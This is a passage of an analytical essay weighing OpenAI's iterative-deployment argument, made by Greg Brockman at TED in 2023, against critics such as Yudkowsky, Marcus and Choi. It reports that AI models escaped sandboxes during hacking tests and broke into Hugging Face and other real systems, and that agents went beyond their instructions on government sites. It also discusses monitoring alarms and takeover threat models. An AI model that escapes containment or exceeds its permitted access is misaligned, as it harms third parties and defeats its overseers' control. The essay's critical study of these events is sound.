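OpenAI's own plans were hard to reconcile with this argument. Two months before the TED talk, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that if AGI came sooner, AI would probably improve more slowly and safely afterwards, partly because the overhang would be smaller. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Garrison Lovely objected in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s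 Safety Strategy* that more chips would add to the overhang Altman had warned of. Lovely reasoned that if human-level AI needs an enormous amount of computing power, the supply may limit how fast AI improves from there. Lovely doubted that anyone would raise $7 trillion, but noted that one per cent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. The version of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the plan invalidated the "entire justification for OpenAI's strategy".

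That goes a little too far, because making more chips doesn't automatically create an overhang if companies use them as soon as they can buy them. But a larger stock of chips does let anyone who discovers a much better training method apply it at a larger scale immediately. Someone who would truly choose 500 years over five should therefore at least hesitate to pay for machines that bring the date closer.

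### 5. Technology advances smoothly

Brockman cited nuclear weapons to argue that people can manage a technology step by step. He said their capability has been "quite smooth over time", although people describe them as a change from zero to one.

How big a jump the atomic bomb was depends on what you measure. The heaviest bombs dropped before August 1945 weighed about ten tons, and the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, a more than thousandfold jump for a single bomb. The change was smaller for a whole air raid, since the firebombing of Tokyo that March killed roughly as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, using hundreds of aircraft. Within nine years of Hiroshima, the United States tested a bomb a thousand times more powerful.

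The United States built the atomic bomb in secret and used it three weeks after the first test, so the public had no time to prepare. This history supports Brockman's case against secrecy, but it is weak evidence for his premise that powerful technologies arrive gradually.

Even if AI improves smoothly, the steps between releases can be large. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that releasing in steps works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from their predecessors. Danger can also increase suddenly while ability improves steadily. If the 40 digits in the addition example were 40 steps of a cyberattack, the same rise from 90% to 99% reliability per step would turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

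### Did ChatGPT force rivals to hurry?

Anderson's most direct charge was that ChatGPT had sent Google and Meta "scrambling to catch up", although he had heard that OpenAI's founders wanted it to hold big companies to account and, if necessary, slow the field down. He said some of these companies complained that OpenAI had forced them to either release AI "without proper guardrails" or go out of business.

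Brockman replied that OpenAI thought about these questions all the time and wouldn't always get it right. He then explained why he feared building in secret and told the GPT-3 story. He didn't say whether ChatGPT had made rivals rush or what OpenAI might do about it. He came closest in his answer about Pandora's box, when he called AI an industry-wide shift. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI alone could have stopped AI, but Anderson had asked about guardrails. Google would surely have released a chatbot eventually, but it might have taken longer over the safety checks.

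There is good evidence that rivals hurried after ChatGPT's success. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote *Decoding Intentions* (2023) for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The paper describes how rivals tried to speed up or get round their safety and ethics reviews, with Google creating a fast-track "green lane" for products. It contrasts this with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the competition "a race to the bottom" in the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*.

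OpenAI may have been hurrying too. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an AI Arms Race*, relayed press reports that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. Brockman told Stratechery in 2026 that the launch was a "low-key research preview" meant to get the infrastructure working before GPT-4 arrived. In both accounts, ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI.

That surprise complicates the claim that companies can learn from release and then correct course. The race may have been the launch's most important effect, and OpenAI didn't foresee it. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model within days, but taking ChatGPT offline in 2023 would not have stopped Google and Meta from competing.

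### The argument in OpenAI's written policy

Altman's post *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already made the case for gradual release, arguing that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and make rules while the stakes were fairly low. Altman also addressed the AI race more directly than Brockman did on stage. He listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that could one day outweigh the benefits of release, and said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if they did.

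In 2025 OpenAI explained its reasoning again in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it treated existing systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to justify, as when it withheld GPT-2. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believed the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

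Miles Brundage, who had worked on GPT-2's release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected to this history. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, so the launch was an early case of iterative deployment and had nothing to do with expecting a sudden leap. Brundage was also the first-named author of the 2022 post behind the Viagra story, so he was not against learning from use. He worried that if OpenAI treated its caution over GPT-2 as a mistake, people with concerns would in future need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise the company would "just keep shipping".

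Brundage seems right about the record. GPT-2's staged release fits Brockman's description of giving people time to respond before the machines are powerful. Little harm followed, but that doesn't show the caution was wasted, because we would expect the same result if it had worked.

The 2025 statement did allow for more caution later. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might restrict it to trusted users, run it only in controlled settings, or release things it had made instead of the model itself. Brockman had also allowed for a change of approach at TED. When Anderson ended by comparing AI to an extraordinary child that everyone must help to teach, Brockman agreed, but added that "this may shift" and that "we've got to take each step as we encounter it". He hoped that public feedback would remain the best path, but didn't say what would change his mind. In August 2026 OpenAI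 paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company, which begin before any release, were growing too.

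## What did critics answer, and how have their objections fared?

Three of Brockman's critics, Gary Marcus, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Yejin Choi, spoke after him in the same TED session. Choi and Marcus doubted that bigger models and more feedback would make AI dependable. Yudkowsky thought that learning from mistakes would eventually get everyone killed. Two more objections, about consent and about harm before release, grew stronger later.

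### Can bigger models learn common sense?

Choi (2023) asked GPT-4 how long thirty pieces of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours. It answered thirty hours, as if they dried one at a time. In her talk, she granted that very large models acquire more and more common sense, but she compared relying on size for the rest to trying to reach the Moon by making the world's tallest building one inch taller at a time.

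She also used a well-known thought experiment, mentioned in Cool Hunting's account of the session, in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible might kill people for raw material. Choi argued that a rule against killing people doesn't solve the problem, because the AI might then destroy all the trees, and nobody can write down everything it shouldn't do. People manage without such a list because they share an understanding of what is obviously unacceptable.

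In *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, Marcus (2023) warned that untrustworthy AI was spreading too fast and called for a global nonprofit to regulate it. According to MediaPost, he also wanted to combine ChatGPT's statistical power with a more trustworthy system based on logic. A year later he graded the session's talks, including his own, and concluded that he and Choi had been the best calibrated. Language models still made things up, and image generators still struggled with the alphabet.

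This judgement of what models can do has aged badly. Leading models have long answered the laundry puzzle correctly. By September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Altman said he hadn't expected that so soon.

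Choi could fairly reply that size alone didn't improve the models. Much of the improvement came from training them to reason at length and letting them use tools. A model that writes and runs code to check its arithmetic is also a modest version of the hybrid Marcus wanted. But Brockman described a contrary result to Stratechery. Some of the "skills", or instructions, that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written to show its models the right way to do things now made Astra perform worse than it did without them.

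The objection about reliability has held up better, although the concern has shifted from wrong answers to unwanted actions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes a case from that summer involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions by reposting public information they had found elsewhere on the internet. A rule against republishing such information would be another item on Choi's endless list.

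More knowledge would help if the agents didn't realise that nobody wanted this, but if they knew and did it anyway, they need a different kind of training.

### What if one mistake is fatal?

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people. He didn't deny that people learn by trial and error. He told TED that people could probably solve the problem with "unlimited time and unlimited retries". His argument was that they won't get them:

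1. Developers will eventually build an AI much smarter than people.
2. If its goals conflict with human survival, people won't be able to stop it.
3. A safety method can work on every weaker system and then fail on this one.
4. After that failure, nobody is left to improve the method.

Eliezer Yudkowsky said that people would have to succeed on "the first critical try" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He thought a six-month pause was far too short to prepare for that, and admitted that he had no realistic plan.

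OpenAI's 2025 statement that progress is continuous mainly answers step 3. If each system is only a little stronger than the last, a safety method that is about to break should fail in small ways first. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that learning from today's products also suits OpenAI's business. That is a reason to examine the argument more closely, but it doesn't make the argument false.

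In MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, one author, writing in a personal capacity, objected that "continuous" doesn't mean slow. Forecasters call progress continuous when new results fall on the existing trend, and a trend can be very steep. OpenAI itself expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years and to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s, and being able to predict such an upheaval doesn't make it manageable.

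The same MIRI response cites OpenAI's 2023 admission that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so its existing methods wouldn't work on superintelligence. OpenAI hoped AI would help find better ones. But an AI able to solve that problem might already be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows which ability comes first. OpenAI conceded that its approach was "not yet proven". The response argues that a company taking such a risk should have to prove it safe, rather than leave critics to prove it dangerous.

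Zvi Mowshowitz was friendlier to gradual release. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he supported it for the models of the time, with proper precautions, partly because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But he expected sudden changes, the worst of them when AI became able to defeat the measures that had contained it, because the same ability would make that failure more dangerous. He thought gradual release could be great only if developers "use it in part to figure out when to stop".

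That is a better test of OpenAI's policy than a count of releases that went well. Suppose a company has made 50 releases without a catastrophe. If every release carried a 6% risk, the chance of that record would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. If the risk were 2%, the chance would be 36%. The record is therefore good evidence against a risk much above 6% per release, but it can't rule out 2%. The calculation also assumes that the next system is like the previous 50, which Yudkowsky denies.

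For the same reason, the fact that AI hasn't killed everyone tells us little. Marcus was happy to report this in 2024, but added that it didn't guarantee safety. Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems much smarter than people, so he would also expect us to survive until they arrive. Evidence about step 3 has to come from how safety methods fail in practice and whether companies respond while the failures are small.

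### Who agreed to take part?

Brockman ended his talk by saying that together people could ensure AGI benefits all of humanity. In his 2024 review, Marcus wrote that he no longer saw benefiting humanity as OpenAI's mission, because the company had used creators' work, largely without their consent, and had not paid most of them. OpenAI argues that US copyright law permits training on publicly available material, and it has bought licences from some large publishers. Those deals do little for illustrators and novelists who have no such publisher to negotiate for them.

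Users can suffer much more serious harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. Seven more lawsuits over harm to users followed in November. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and introduced parental controls in September 2025. In court, it denied responsibility for Raine's death.

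Courts have to judge the lawsuits' allegations about particular conversations on the evidence. Whatever they decide, OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation. Short tests miss this kind of fault and real use exposes it, as Brockman would expect. But the people whose conversations expose the fault suffer any harm it causes, and only later users benefit from its discovery.

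In 2023, Altman argued for gradual release because it would let society learn while the stakes were fairly low. But stakes that are low for society can be extremely high for one family. The company sees averages, which may well be good. Brockman told Stratechery that about 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. If one in 10,000 of them got seriously harmful advice (an invented rate), that would be 30,000 people every week, even if everyone else were better off.

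Medicine also learns from use, since some side effects appear only after a drug goes on sale. But volunteers in a drug trial know they are in one, and regulators can stop it. ChatGPT's users accept terms of service, which is much weaker consent, and creators and bystanders don't agree to anything. Marcus's proposed global agency would have addressed part of this by giving someone other than the developer a say.

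### What about harm before release?

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, reported a security breach. On 21 July OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused the breach during a test of their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). The models had got out of their sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain them, and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the breach "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

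OpenAI at first treated this mainly as a security problem. It later explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, ones people didn't want, to solve hard tasks. A highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. OpenAI called the incident the most severe case of its kind it had found. The models broke into another company to complete a test, which is a fair real-world match for Choi's paperclip maker.

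In 2023, Brockman contrasted building AI in secret with letting reality hit you in the face. In the Hugging Face incident, the harm fell on someone other than the developer, and it happened before any release. The incident supports his fear of secret development, because a model can do damage while the public doesn't know it exists. But it also means that releasing models publicly in careful steps isn't enough, since a model with tools can affect the outside world as soon as its developer starts to train or test it.

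Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May, before the breach, and let the test continue. This is awkward for both sides of the argument about fatal mistakes. Small failures did come before the large one, as OpenAI's continuous view predicts, but the company didn't act on them in time. According to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, the breach led to the training pause that OpenAI announced in August and to a shift of resources towards safety.

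A separate event led OpenAI to pause training again in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on the 20th. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an agent that was supposed to be looking up information reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI judged the escape less serious than earlier incidents.

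On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training and testing its latest models and using them internally with tools. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running normally. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. It announced the pause within hours of disclosing the unrelated incidents on government websites, so the two are easy to confuse.

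An alarm within 15 minutes is a great improvement on letting a test continue after escapes in May. The cases differ too much for a strict comparison, but OpenAI seems to have learned something. But the training run already penalised such escapes, and the agent escaped anyway. OpenAI decided to abandon that run and start a new one with more measures against this behaviour.

Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. The same newspaper reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three in which models had got out and reached real systems, after mistakes in setting up the test environments. That is about one run in 47,000, a low rate that would still produce about 21 escapes in a million runs. Hacking tests are unusually likely to cause trouble, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary work. But two affected companies hadn't noticed anything until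 Anthropic told them, so waiting for victims to complain would not have revealed the problem.

### What does Brockman say now?

In September 2026, Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman why OpenAI hadn't used its own models to check its sandbox, since it had talked in February about the coming danger from hacking models. Brockman replied that the test had been running in a sandbox and that the AI had been "very creative" in getting out. He said some of OpenAI's best engineers had also built a more secure sandbox early in the year, but he didn't say whether the models that reached Hugging Face had been running in it.

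He also argued that starting a couple of months earlier would have achieved much less, because the models available to search for weaknesses were much weaker. That may be true of finding obscure flaws, but it is a poor excuse in the case of the late-May warnings, because responding to them required people to stop a test and didn't require a better model. Since then, he said, OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and had used Astra to find and help fix weaknesses.

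The interviewer then asked whether giving AI fewer rules would eventually make it uncontrollable. "I would say we're into the AGI era now," Brockman answered. He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He said safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development", and that OpenAI would raise its standards for them step by step as its models became more capable.

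On 30 November, Brockman and Altman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the statement's two principles. The first is "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The second is a requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability.

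Part of their reasoning is close to Yudkowsky's. They wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*), but they still considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

The statement leaves the hardest choices open. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check that companies comply, or give a penalty for those that don't. The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but the statement doesn't define how much monitoring is enough.

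OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, the score for how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(average log of the probability the model gave to each actual next word))

If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were picking at random from four words. If the probability rises to 1/3, the perplexity falls to 3. A limit would bar any company from going below a certain score unless it showed that its safeguards were good enough.

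The text-prediction score takes little computation and is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. But it only partly measures what people fear, because extra training on rewards or access to better tools can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction. Human performance is also not a useful baseline, because language models overtook people at predicting the next word years ago. A limit on intelligence "relative to people" would need another test to connect the score with human abilities.

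Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies have to stop when they can't show that their safeguards work, but it fairly describes the text so far, because nobody has set the limits yet. OpenAI can at least point to its September pause, which it says came "at a real competitive cost".

The largest change since the TED talk is in the burden of proof. Under the November principles, a company needs evidence of safety before it takes the next step, which is closer to what MIRI's author had asked for. In 2023 Brockman wanted to release AI in steps, find out what went wrong and correct it, and he named no condition for stopping. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as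 top leaders exit* (2024) reported. Brockman and Altman replied that there was "no proven playbook" and that empirical understanding could help, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

Limits aren't entirely new to Brockman, though. A month after TED, he, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, published proposals for governing superintelligence that included international oversight and a possible yearly cap on how much the most advanced AI improves. They didn't want similar rules for much weaker systems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* recounts. So he can say that he always expected the rules to change near superintelligence, and that AI is now close enough.

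His own warning about an overhang still applies, because one could build up while companies wait at a threshold to prove that their safeguards work. Shared limits would therefore have to govern how quickly companies restart as well as when they stop, and bind companies that would rather not wait. Condon reported that President Trump agreed in September with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI's dangers, but told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".
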